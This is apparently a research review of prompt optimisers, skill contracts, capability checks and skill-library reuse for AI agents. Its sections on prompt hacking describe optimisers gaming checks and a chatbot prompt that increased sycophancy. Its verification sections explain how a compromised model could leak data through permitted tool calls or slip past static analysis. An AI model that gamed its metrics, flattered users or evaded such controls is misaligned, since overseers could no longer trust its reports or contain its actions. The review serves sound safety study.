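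GEPA's extra features seem to help most on tasks that take several steps of search or reasoning. GEPA led on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math with both models Chen tested, and on AIME-2025 with Qwen3-8B. When Chen raised the HotpotQA budget to 6,120 rollouts, DCPS reached 63.67 with GPT-4.1 Mini, still slightly behind GEPA. One plausible reason is that DCPS gets none of GEPA's feedback about missing documents. Chen notes that his experiment can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of GEPA's other features.

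Each compound-system result comes from a single selected run, so differences of a few points might disappear if the runs were repeated. The scores also depend heavily on the experimental set-up. With its original prompts, Qwen3-8B scored 47.33 on AIME-2025 in Chen's experiment and 27.33 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment. This 20-point difference is larger than the gain from any optimiser on that benchmark in either study. *FAPO* (2026) reports GEPA scores ranging from 3.78 points below the published ones to 7.97 points above them, although its experiments used a newer model to rewrite the prompts. Scores are therefore much safer to compare within one study than between studies.

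Chen ran a second control on StablePrompt, an optimiser that uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Without this training, the method did about as well on text classification, at roughly a third of the cost. The trained version scored about two points higher on open-ended tasks and on a broad test of academic knowledge.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *SAGE*. SAGE is a group of agents that run code to find patterns in a program's errors, investigate the likely causes and write new prompts. In the simplest alternative, a random search, a model received the current prompt with a summary of its errors and wrote varied replacements. Both methods used the same prompt-writing model and number of candidates.

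| Benchmark | Original prompt | Random search | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 67.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Labelling items in financial reports (FiNER) | 70.7 | 77.5 | 76.5 |
| Tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | 63.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The detailed investigation raised or lowered the score by about one point. The random search saw a summary of errors, so it had more help than DCPS, but both studies still suggest that most of the gain comes from generating reasonable prompts and testing them properly. A simple optimiser may therefore be enough for developers, but the quality of the test set becomes very important.

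### Overfitting and longer prompts

An optimiser that scores many prompts on a few tasks will probably pick one whose high score is partly luck, so its score drops on new tasks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In Chen's IFBench run with GPT-4.1 Mini, the winning DCPS prompts scored 96.7 on the validation tasks and 51.5 on the test. On LiveBench-Math, a larger search budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score, because the search had more chances to find prompts that scored well by luck.

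Other optimisers also show smaller gains on new tasks than on the tasks used for selection. *SPLICE* (2026) reports a search that gained 5.9 points on the tasks it used for selection and 0.1 on a separate set. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks. On 500 new tasks, the gain was 0.079, which was statistically significant but only about two-fifths of the gain on the validation tasks.

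Zhu and colleagues corrected for this effect when they used SAGE on Ash, a mental-health chatbot with real users. In each of eight cycles, they tested new prompts against the current one for about 48 hours and kept the prompt that most increased the share of users who returned the next day. If no candidate won, they made no change. They then shrank each winner's measured gain δ towards the average for all candidates:

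adjusted gain = μ + b(δ − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

μ is the average effect of the 19 tested candidates, τ is the estimated spread of the true effects and s is the standard error of the measurement. A noisier measurement makes b smaller, so the formula discounts the measured gain more. The winner of the last cycle had a measured gain of 6.53%. With μ = 1.02%, τ = 1.88% and s = 3.07%, b is about 0.27 and the adjusted gain is 2.53%. Over all eight cycles, the correction reduced the total relative gain from 29.4% to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

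Long prompts can be a sign of overfitting, because an optimiser can keep adding rules that fit only its training tasks. For PUPA, DCPS wrote a 742-character prompt with one general rule for the module that removes private information. The DCPS program's prompts totalled 1,459 characters, compared with 6,074 for GEPA. According to Chen, GEPA's prompts included exceptions drawn from particular training cases that didn't suit the test questions, and GEPA scored four points lower than DCPS. But this was one run, and GEPA scored 94.47 on PUPA in the study by Agrawal and colleagues. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts were more than three times as long as DCPS's and did better.

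SAGE's prompt for FiNER grew to about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) because the agents kept adding rules for telling similar labels apart. The simpler methods' prompts levelled off at about 3,000. SAGE scored highest on the training tasks but one point below random search on the test, a difference of about four questions out of 441. The extra rules therefore did little harm to accuracy, but they gave a reviewer four times as much to read with no gain on the test. On AppWorld, SAGE produced the shortest prompts of the three methods, at about 1,500 tokens, so a more elaborate optimiser doesn't always produce longer prompts.

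### Prompts that game the metric

A prompt can also raise the score by making answers fit the scoring rule. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a mild case, in which GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8% on a set of maths problems. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer in the expected format, with exact values instead of decimals. This turned near-misses into correct answers and cut the response time by 30%. A developer might well want both changes, but they don't show that the model became better at maths.

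Singhal and colleagues measured a more serious problem, which they call prompt hacking. They took 148 prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each contained instructions a computer can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. They then improved each prompt with two optimisers, TextGrad and their own method, PrefPO. TextGrad has a language model criticise the output and revises the prompt in response. PrefPO has one model choose the better of two outputs without seeing the prompts, and another model rewrite the prompt that produced the worse output.

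In one case, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". The output then passed the check more reliably, but the user had never asked for exactly 65. Other optimised prompts banned words that the originals allowed. A language model judged whether each optimised prompt contained such a hack.

| Measure | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO told to make minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that passed all 20 attempts | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
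| Prompts flagged as hacking | 85.8% | 37.2% | 31% |
| Length compared with the original | 14.7 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Increase in repetition, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.012 |

TextGrad's prompts passed only slightly more often than PrefPO's, but the judge flagged more than twice as many of them for hacking. Telling PrefPO to make minimal changes further reduced hacking and prompt length, but lowered the pass rate by almost seven points.

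The absolute rates are uncertain, since the judge also flagged 12.8% of the prompts before any optimiser had changed them. No human checked the hacking labels, and the researchers were testing their own method against a competitor. They didn't measure hacking for GEPA or MIPROv2, which write one prompt for a set of tasks instead of revising each prompt separately. On the nine reasoning tasks, they found that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO.

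Optimisers can also weaken requirements that the metric leaves out. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), a preregistered study, tested three optimisers on prompts that restricted the output format. The optimised prompts tended to encourage open reasoning despite the restriction, which was harmful when output length was tightly limited.

The Ash chatbot is an example with higher stakes. In the fourth cycle, one candidate prompt had an acceptable effect on the number of returning users, but 13.78% of messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. Zhu and colleagues rejected the candidate because they measured sycophancy separately and barred any prompt that made it worse. If they had measured only returning users, they would have had no reason to reject it.

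### Results on newer models

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from small or older models, because the main comparisons of GEPA, DCPS, PrefPO and SAGE all tested models released in 2025 or earlier, several of them small. Results on stronger models are fewer and more mixed.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 with OPRO, an optimiser that shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and has it write better ones. None of the models improved significantly on either of two sets of security reviews. Opus 4.7 improved the most, from 37% to 45% on a set of 49 cases. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. On the other set, of 40 cases, even a 20-point gap between two models was not statistically significant.

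Some tasks leave a strong model no room to improve. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect validation score throughout the GEPA search, so the optimiser had no failures to learn from.

But large gains are still possible on harder tasks. *Mara Chain* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) optimised skills for GLM-5, an open model from 2026, on AppWorld. The agent completed 48.2% of the standard test tasks with an empty skill, 83.3% with a skill from GEPA, and 89.9% with one from Mara Chain, which revises a failed candidate for several steps before abandoning it. Mara Chain reached a validation score of 0.8 after 3,280 rollouts, while GEPA needed 9,514.

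Zhu and colleagues report a GEPA score of 64.9% on the same AppWorld test, only 1.2 points above their starting prompt. The two studies used different models, and Lyu and colleagues optimised whole skills with scripts and reference files. Lyu and colleagues also started from nothing, which left more to gain. A skill can tell an agent how a particular set of apps works, which even a capable model may not know in advance. As models improve, optimised text may still help most by supplying this kind of knowledge, but two studies with so many differences are not enough to establish that.

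### Moving an optimised prompt to another model

Developers change models often, and they can easily copy a prompt to the new one. In the most favourable result, Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.00 points, about three-quarters of the gain from optimising on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports that prompts found on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters also made the outputs of two much larger Qwen3 models more varied and original.

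Transfer in general is less reliable. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimised for one model lowered other models' accuracy on a test of logical inference by 1.4% on average. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the search. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a simple handwritten prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning did better than GEPA's on both benchmarks.

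A prompt optimised for one model can also make another perform much worse than it did with its starting prompt. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, Qwen3-8B scored 50.74 with its starting prompt and 52.28 with one optimised for it. With a prompt optimised for a Gemini model, it scored 23.64 because it missed many more errors.

These results make sense if an optimised prompt contains both advice about the task and corrections for one model's habits. The sentence about looking up the year of an event is advice about the task, so it should help any model that doesn't already do this. A correction may be useless or harmful to a model with different habits. A developer who changes models therefore needs to rerun the tests and perhaps recompile. Recompiling is cheap, at an average of about $8 to $11 per benchmark in Chen's experiments with GPT-4.1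 Mini, but it produces a new prompt that no reviewer has read.

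## What a skill contract states and what can be checked

The third premise is that people can read stored artifacts and check their contracts. A reviewer can compare a skill with the specific requirements in its contract. For a skill that adds up a company's expenses in a spreadsheet, the functional contract might require a total for each category that matches the listed amounts. The capability contract might allow the skill to change files in one folder but forbid it to use the network. The skill could meet either contract while breaking the other. For example, it could produce correct totals but send the spreadsheet to a stranger.

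A publisher computes a digital signature from a skill's files with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files came from the holder of the secret key and haven't changed since they were signed. The signature checks neither contract. As Metere (2026) points out in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, it doesn't show whether the skill behaves as its author claims. For example, an expenses skill that contains a faulty formula can have a valid signature and still produce wrong totals.

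### Functional contracts and the validation gap

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, write a skill as a contract with five parts:

s = (P, O, A, V, F)

P is the precondition for calling the skill, and O is the operation it carries out. A is the artifact it produces, with a stated type. V is a validator, a check on that artifact, and F is the set of known failure modes. A complete contract for the expenses skill might look like this:

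| Part | Expenses skill |
|---|---|
| Precondition (P) | The workbook has a sheet named Expenses with the columns Category and Amount. All amounts are in one currency |
| Operation (O) | Run `summarise.py`, which adds up the amounts in each category and writes the totals to a new sheet |
| Typed artifact (A) | A workbook with a sheet named Summary, which has a text column, Category, and a number column, Total |
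| Validator (V) | Check that the totals on Summary add up to the sum of all amounts on Expenses, including numbers stored as text |
| Known failure modes (F) | The script skips numbers stored as text. A misspelt category gets a row of its own |

Suppose the Expenses sheet lists 120 and 50 for travel and 80 for meals, and someone has entered the 50 as text. The script skips the 50 and writes totals of 120 and 80. The Summary sheet has a text column and a number column, so the artifact has the correct type. The validator compares the sum of the totals, 200, with the sum of the expenses, 250, and rejects the result.

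If the skill has no validator, V is empty and SkillOps records a validation gap. The wrong total then passes to whatever uses the workbook next, such as a skill that emails the summary to the finance director.

Even with a validator, the contract covers only the errors its author thought of. If the script swapped the two categories, it would report 80 for travel and 170 for meals. The sum would still be 250, so V would accept the report. An optimiser that used V as its metric would get no signal to correct the mistake.

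Developers could attach checks like V to language-model programs before skills had a common format. DSPy Assertions, an early form, let a programmer state a condition that a module's output must meet. If the output fails, DSPy runs the module again with the failed output and an error message in its prompt. ContractSkill checks each step inside the skill. In the expenses skill, a check after the reading step could compare the number of amounts with the number of filled rows. It would find two amounts for three filled rows, so a developer would know to correct the reading step rather than the addition.

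### Using contracts to maintain a library

Contracts also let software compare skills. If the artifact of one skill satisfies part of another's precondition, SkillOps records a dependency between them. It separately records whether their data types match. For example, a skill that emails the Summary sheet depends on the expenses skill. If the emailing skill expects a plain text table instead of a workbook, SkillOps inserts an adapter that converts the workbook into a table.

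SkillOps scores each skill on five points: how often it has helped with recent tasks, whether it duplicates another skill, whether its types match those of the skills it connects to, how often it fails and whether it has a validator. It then maintains the library with five kinds of change:

- It merges duplicates and keeps the more useful version.
- It retires duplicates that agents rarely use successfully.
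- It repairs a skill with missing scripts by copying them from a duplicate that still has them.
- It fills a validation gap by copying a checklist from a matching skill.
- It adds adapters between skills whose types don't match.

The current version of SkillOps follows fixed rules and makes almost no calls to a language model, so maintenance takes little compute. When a skill lacks a validator, SkillOps can copy a checklist from a matching skill, but only if a matching skill has one. The copied checklist may also miss errors specific to the new skill.

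An optional step spreads warnings along dependencies. It repeatedly updates each skill's risk score with the formula

new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it depends on

If an emailing skill with a risk of 0.2 depends on an expenses skill with a risk of 0.8, the first update with α = 0.5 would give the emailing skill a score of 0.5. SkillOps could then add a check to the emailing skill before it had ever failed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this step did not improve task success, because the planner doesn't yet use the validators when it selects skills.

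SkillOps was tested with GPT-4o-mini on 185 tasks from the household game ALFWorld. Each agent wrote a plan instead of playing the game, and the plan counted as a success only if it exactly matched an annotated sequence of actions. With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps succeeded on 79.5% of tasks as a complete planner. The best alternative, which had GPT-4o-mini rank the skills, succeeded on 70.6%.

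The contracts may not account for this lead. In another test, Song and colleagues gave both planners the same structured details of each task, and both scored 79.5%. Without those details, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the other planner 70.8%. However, a different table in the paper lists the other planner's score without the details as 51.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Maintenance alone had little effect. When other agents used a library that SkillOps had cleaned, their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from 38.2% to 41.1%, was for an agent that finds skills by both keywords and meaning. The library in this test contained only curated skills, with no defects added, so there may have been little to repair.

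The results for validators are hard to interpret. Removing the action that adds them cut SkillOps's success rate from 79.5% to 38.0%, but removing all library maintenance, which includes that action, cut it only to 71.9%. The planner can also insert validators while it builds a plan, which may explain the difference. The grader compared sequences of actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a validator would catch a wrong total in a spreadsheet.

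### Contracts written from existing instructions

Most skills are ordinary prose without a contract, so someone has to write one. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for a library of 500 skills. It splits the skill documents at their headings into 5,709 passages and groups those that seem to describe the same procedure. GPT-4o-mini then drafts a contract for each group, specifying when to use the procedure, its inputs and outputs, the conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and any side effects.

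Four automatic checks decide whether to accept the draft:

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Coverage | How many of the words in the contract's description, inputs and outputs appear in the original passages |
| Binding | How often the name of each required input overlaps with the text of the passages |
| Replacement | Whether a call to the contract could replace a passage without breaking the document's structure |
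| Risk | Whether the attached scripts contain dangerous operations, such as forced deletion of whole folders or undeclared network access |

With strict thresholds, the system accepted 49 contracts and none of the 30 deliberately bad ones that Li and colleagues used to set those thresholds. None of the four checks runs the skill. Three compare the contract with the prose it came from, and the fourth scans the scripts for known dangers. If the instructions for the expenses skill said to add up the Amount column but didn't mention numbers stored as text, an accepted contract could omit them too.

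An agent that retrieves a converted skill gets the contract and action templates, which show the exact form of each command. In ALFWorld, a template might be "heat {object} with {appliance}". Li and colleagues ran 134 games three times with GPT-4o-mini. The agent won 82 of the 402 games (20.4%) with converted skills and 47 (11.7%) with the original prose. With converted skills, it also read 22.8% less input text per game.

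When the agent got the contract without the templates, it did worse than with the original prose. A contract that is convenient for a reviewer may therefore leave out details that the model needs.

A model can also misapply a correct procedure. In one failed game, the task was to cool a pan, but the example in the skill used a pot. The agent copied the pot into its plan, then tried to cool the pan before picking it up. In another game with the same contract and template, the agent checked its surroundings, filled in the right object, and won.

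A contract's headings seem to matter less than its content. *Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) compared skills organised under headings such as inputs, permissions, human approval and verification with plain skills containing similar information. On 15 synthetic business tasks, language-model judges scored the contractual version slightly higher for six models and slightly lower for two. For GPT-5.5, the contractual version scored 4.989 and the plain version 4.922.

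Liu also rewrote eight public skills as contracts and tested them with six models. The rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3%. This is a more useful gain, but the experiment did not test the same added information without the contract headings, so the improvement may come from clearer rules about what the agent should do rather than from the headings. The headings still make it easier for a reviewer to spot a missing approval rule.

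### Capability contracts

A written rule about permissions has an effect only if the model follows it or other software enforces it. Liu tested this in 192 simulated tasks where agents could attempt high-risk actions, such as changing business records. Skills usually reduced these attempts, but the effect varied by model. Liu concludes that contractual skills do not replace controls on the tools themselves.

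*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 systems and 51 academic papers, discusses the experimental `allowed-tools` field in the Agent Skills format. In one example from Claude Code's documentation, a skill for saving code changes lists three commands in this field. Claude Code can then run them without asking the user, but only during the turn in which the user calls the skill. The skill's instructions can remain in the context window after this permission ends. The field therefore approves some commands in advance rather than limiting everything the skill may do.

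Enforcement also has to cover every way of performing an action. When Xia and colleagues applied their checks to the agent frameworks Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, they found a route through the command line that the rules for file tools did not cover. Preventing the expenses skill from changing a file with the file tool gives little protection if the skill can still run any command.

SkillFortify checks a skill before anyone installs it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes eight kinds of resource that a skill might use: files, the network, environment variables, the command shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. For each resource, a skill can have one of four levels of access:

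NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN

The analysis is a form of abstract interpretation, which works out a program's possible effects without running it on real data. SkillFortify infers access from patterns in the skill's text and code. A web address implies at least READ access to the network, and a request that sends data implies WRITE. A shell command implies WRITE access to the shell. References to reading or writing files imply the corresponding access.

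SkillFortify then compares the inferred access with the access that the author declared. A violation is any resource for which the inferred level is higher. The table applies these rules to two versions of the expenses skill:

| Resource | Declared | Inferred from version 1 | Inferred from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | WRITE | WRITE | WRITE |
| Shell | WRITE | WRITE | WRITE |
| Network | NONE | NONE | READ |
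| The other five | NONE | NONE | NONE |

In version 1, the instructions tell the agent to run the script, which reads the expenses and writes the Summary sheet. Every inferred level matches the declared one, so the skill passes. In version 2, the author adds the web address of the company's expenses policy for human readers. SkillFortify infers network access from the address and reports a violation, which is a false alarm because the script never opens the address. The author can remove the address or declare access that the skill doesn't need.

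False alarms are the price of a guarantee in the other direction. Bhardwaj proves a soundness theorem, which states that a skill with no reported violations never exceeds its declared access. For any resource r that skill s uses at level ℓ, the proof has two steps:

ℓ ≤ Cap_I(s)(r) ≤ Cap_D(s)(r)

Cap_I is the inferred access, and Cap_D is the declared access. The first inequality holds if the analysis never infers less access than the skill uses. SkillFortify checks the second when it looks for violations. If both hold, the skill's actual access stays within the declared limits.

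The theorem depends on the first inequality, which holds only for behaviour that the rules cover. Suppose the expenses script reads two pieces of text from a settings file and joins them into a web address. Neither piece looks like an address, and the complete address exists only while the script is running, so the analysis may miss the network access. The same problem arises when a script assembles a shell command from parts. Bhardwaj acknowledges that such skills may need testing at run time.

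The rules also describe access in broad categories. A shell command can copy a file or contact another computer, but the rule for shell commands raises only the shell level. A user who approves WRITE access to the shell may be approving much more than the table shows. Network READ has a similar weakness because an ordinary request to read a page can include private data in the address.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms on the benign skills, and its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 96.15%. Together, these results imply that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. The score may overstate how well SkillFortify detects new attacks, because Bhardwaj used some of the same research on malicious skills to write the detection patterns and build the test. A more elaborate check on how data moves through a skill found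 nothing that the pattern matching had missed.

A sandbox could also check each action as it happens, including actions that a script assembles at run time. Bhardwaj specifies one, but the current version of SkillFortify doesn't include it. Comparing inferred access with declared access works only if the skill's author has declared some. According to Bhardwaj, none of the three main skill ecosystems has a formal way to limit a skill to its declared capabilities.

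### How verification affects human approval

An agent can also ask a person for approval before it does anything risky. Metere expects busy users to approve requests without reading them if the agent asks every time. He proposes that the software ask less often about skills that have passed stronger checks.

His scheme separates reversible actions, which the software can undo by itself (such as a file change held in a temporary buffer), from irreversible ones, such as sending an email or deleting a file from someone else's server. Reversible actions go ahead at every level of verification, and the table shows what happens to irreversible ones.

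| Level | Evidence | Declared irreversible action | Undeclared irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Ask for approval | Ask for approval |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared capabilities | Proceed and record it | Ask for approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to cause damage | Proceed, but end the session if the records don't match what happened | Ask for approval |
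| Formal | Software can check a proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | Same as tested | Same as tested |

A skill gains the most freedom at the declared level. If the expenses skill declares that it may send email and a signer approves it, the skill can send messages without asking the user each time. That approval depends on how well the signer read the skill. The formal level requires much stronger evidence but gives the skill no further freedom at run time.

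Metere is inconsistent about undeclared actions. Under the rules for each level, they require approval, as in the table, but in another passage the software denies them. Either a person or a fixed policy can give approval.

Nobody can raise a skill's level during a session, and the agent can't change a loaded skill without approval. A changed skill counts as a new artifact and needs verification before the next session, so an agent that improves its own skills would have to submit each improvement for checking.

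The tested level depends on comparing the software's log with the state of the world. Let D be the set of changes that actually occurred in a chosen group of files, and let S be the set of approved actions that the log records as successful. The check passes if D and S contain the same pairs of operation and target, the same number of times. It fails if the expenses skill deletes a file without approval, because D then contains a deletion that is missing from S. It also fails if the log records a deletion that never happened, or if an approved action silently fails or affects the wrong file.

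The check doesn't examine the contents of a change. If a skill is approved to write to a workbook and fills it with wrong totals, the check still passes because the operation and target match what was approved. The check can also miss an agent that reads private data and sends it out by a hidden route.

Metere tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs, with four kinds of planted fault and a set of clean runs. It caught every fault and raised no false alarms. The definition nearly guarantees this result, because each planted fault makes D and S differ. The experiment is good evidence that the software implements the check correctly, but it doesn't measure how often real skills cause other kinds of harm. Metere is affiliated with Enclawed, the company that develops the software he uses as his reference implementation.

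### Proofs about scripts and the model that reads the instructions

A programmer can analyse `summarise.py` because the rules of its programming language determine what each line does. SKILL.md has no such rules, so a model has to interpret its fixed text in every session, alongside the user's request and whatever else is in the context window. Given the instruction "tidy the Expenses sheet before adding up", one model might correct the spacing and another might delete rows that look like duplicates, and a proof about the script doesn't cover this choice.

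Loading a skill also doesn't mean that the agent followed it. In Xia and colleagues' example, which uses Anthropic's PDF skill, a record that Claude opened the main file and the guide to forms shows only that it loaded them. Records of a run can connect the skill to the agent's later actions, but they don't prove that the skill caused those actions.

In a follow-up paper, Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes a way to reach the formal level despite this problem. He treats the scripts as predictable programs and the model as an adversary that might request any action at any time. The proposal doesn't try to prove what the model will do. It tries to prove that the surrounding software keeps the skill within its declared capabilities, in three layers:

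1. **Script analysis.** Software works out every effect that each script could have and compares the result with the declared capabilities. If a script builds and runs new code, the analysis assumes that it could do anything, so the skill fails.
2. **Typed dispatch.** Every tool call from the model goes through one function that accepts only declared capabilities. If the expenses skill hasn't declared network access, this function rejects any request to use the network.
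3. **Bounded model checking.** Software searches all possible sequences of tool calls up to a certain length. It looks for one in which the world changes without a matching record of an approved action.

The script analysis rejects what it can't analyse, so it is stricter than SkillFortify about commands that a script builds at run time. Capabilities are also more specific, because a skill declares access to a particular folder or website instead of to files or the network in general.

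Metere applies the method to a skill that downloads web pages and summarises them. The skill's author had declared access to one group of websites and permission to read a folder of saved pages. The script analysis showed that the skill also wrote to that folder. The author could then declare the write access or change the script. A reviewer could easily miss this kind of mismatch in a longer program, and finding it requires no assumption about the model.

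The publisher supplies the results of all three layers with the skill. When the agent starts, its software repeats the checks and lowers the skill to the declared level if any of them fails. A user would therefore have to trust the checking software and the person who signed the results, but not take the publisher's word for the proof.

The released software is simpler than the theory. Its script analysis matches patterns in the text, although the proof assumes an analysis that never misses an effect. For the third layer, it lists possible sequences one by one. With D declared capabilities and sequences of K calls, the number of sequences is

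(D + 1)ᴷ

The extra 1 represents any undeclared capability. Metere considers listing every sequence feasible for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 210 million sequences. But he also says the search should typically cover about 100 calls. With only three capabilities, that would require 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. His worked example covers 100 calls with Z3, a logic solver that doesn't have to list every sequence, but the released version doesn't use a solver by default.

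The central definition is also stronger than the layers can guarantee. Metere defines a skill as contained if every capability in the record of a session is a declared one, and he includes requests that the software denied. Typed dispatch can reject a request for network access, but it can't stop the model from making one. A single rejected request for an undeclared capability would therefore mean that the skill was not contained, even though the software had worked as intended. The layers can at most support the weaker claim that no request for an undeclared capability succeeds, which is still the claim that matters most for security.

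That claim concerns one skill in one runtime, so it doesn't rule out harm from combining skills that are each safe alone. Metere also lists risks that remain for a single skill. The model could reveal private information in an ordinary reply to the user, without a tool call. Someone could trick or pressure a user into approving a harmful request. An outside program could change a file between the approval and the action.

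The largest gap is in checking how the model uses the capabilities it has. Metere calculates that a compromised model can leak at most log₂(D + 1) bits per tool call, where D is the number of capabilities, so a skill with three capabilities can leak 2 bits. This limit counts only the choice of capability, but a permitted email or web request can also contain a whole document. If the expenses skill may change files in its folder, the model can also misread "tidy the sheet" and delete half the expenses. The validator in the functional contract would then find that the Summary totals matched the remaining rows.

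## Whether reused skills make capability compound

The second premise holds that developers and agents can store gains and reuse them, so that the gains compound. It combines three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. A skill helps once. An agent does a task better with the skill than without it.
2. Skills add up. A library raises performance on many tasks, because each skill keeps helping wherever it applies.
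3. Gains compound. The skills already in the library make later gains larger or cheaper.

The expenses skill from the previous section provides a one-time gain if it helps an agent get more totals right. It contributes to compounding only if it makes other good skills, such as one for annual budgets, easier to produce.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the third claim. Suppose the first round of work on a library raises an agent's success rate by 5 percentage points, and each later round gains r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is

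5 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

| Rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 15 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 25 | 37.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 50 | 129.8 |

With r = 0.5, the total approaches 10 points without passing it. With r = 1, it grows steadily, and with r above 1 it accelerates. The last figure in the table is impossible for a success rate, which can't exceed 100%. Any benchmark with a maximum score will therefore make growth look slower near the top, however fast the underlying capability is growing.

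Interpreting r also requires a comparison. Developers tend to find the easy improvements first, so r may fall below 1 even when old skills are helping to build new ones. It may also rise above 1 only because the later rounds used more resources. A fair test would run the later rounds twice with the same resources each time, once with the earlier skills and once without them.

### Voyager's growing library

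Voyager, the 2023 Minecraft system that Leahy and Alfour took as a model, is the best-known example of a library that seemed to compound. For each new goal, it looked up the stored programs with the most relevant descriptions and put them in GPT-4's prompt. The researchers also ran the agent without the library, which is roughly the comparison a test of compounding needs, and its progress tended to level off in the later stages of the game.

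However, Minecraft suits this kind of learning unusually well because its recipes build on one another. A player needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, the wooden pickaxe to mine stone, and a stone pickaxe to mine iron, so a program for an early step is almost certain to be useful again. Office work and mathematics are less regular, so Voyager's result doesn't show how often an agent would reuse its skills there.

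### Two libraries that were hardly reused

LEGO-Prover and TroVE build libraries of reusable skills for mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes proofs in Isabelle, a formal language whose software can check every step, and stores lemmas (small proven results) for use in later proofs. TroVE answers questions by writing Python programs and stores helper functions. Both papers reported better accuracy than systems without a library.

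*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined how the two systems used their libraries. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to its successful proofs. One lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. To allow for small changes in wording, the researchers also searched for the lemmas' names and found six that appeared in two proofs and none that appeared in more.

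TroVE's records weren't public, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the system again on 3,201 test questions. It finished with 15 functions in its libraries. TroVE reused only two of them in correct solutions: a test for perfect squares, once, and a test for prime numbers, twice.

Accuracy scores didn't reveal this because both systems also gave the model extra chances to get each answer right. LEGO-Prover attempted each problem up to 100 times. When a lemma failed, a second process could try again to prove it, so the system could correct its mistakes on one problem without carrying anything over to another. TroVE wrote 15 programs for each question and chose the most common answer. Five used the library, five didn't, and five included a new helper function. Voting among more answers usually improves accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show whether an improvement came from voting or reuse.

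Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then removed reuse while keeping the extra attempts. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate database for each problem, and it solved only one problem fewer than the original on a random set of 12. For TroVE, they replaced the five programs that used the library with more of the other two kinds. Accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested, two of them by a statistically significant amount. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The LEGO-Prover and TroVE papers had also reported comparisons of this kind, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues judge that those comparisons removed too much at once to isolate the effect of reuse.

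Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si returned to LEGO-Prover with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). They found that models could use stored lemmas. GPT-4o-mini copied a lemma word for word in 13 of its 189 successful proofs. But none of the three models tested used the same lemma word for word in two successful proofs. The researchers also measured how much of each lemma survived in a proof after editing. The lemmas in a prompt influenced the proof of that problem, but they were no more likely than other stored lemmas to resemble parts of two different proofs.

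They also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model to turn an English proof directly into a formal one. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as one Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and share of the test set | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same compute |
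|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the stronger models, LEGO-Prover outperformed the other method when both had the same number of attempts, but not when both had the same amount of compute.

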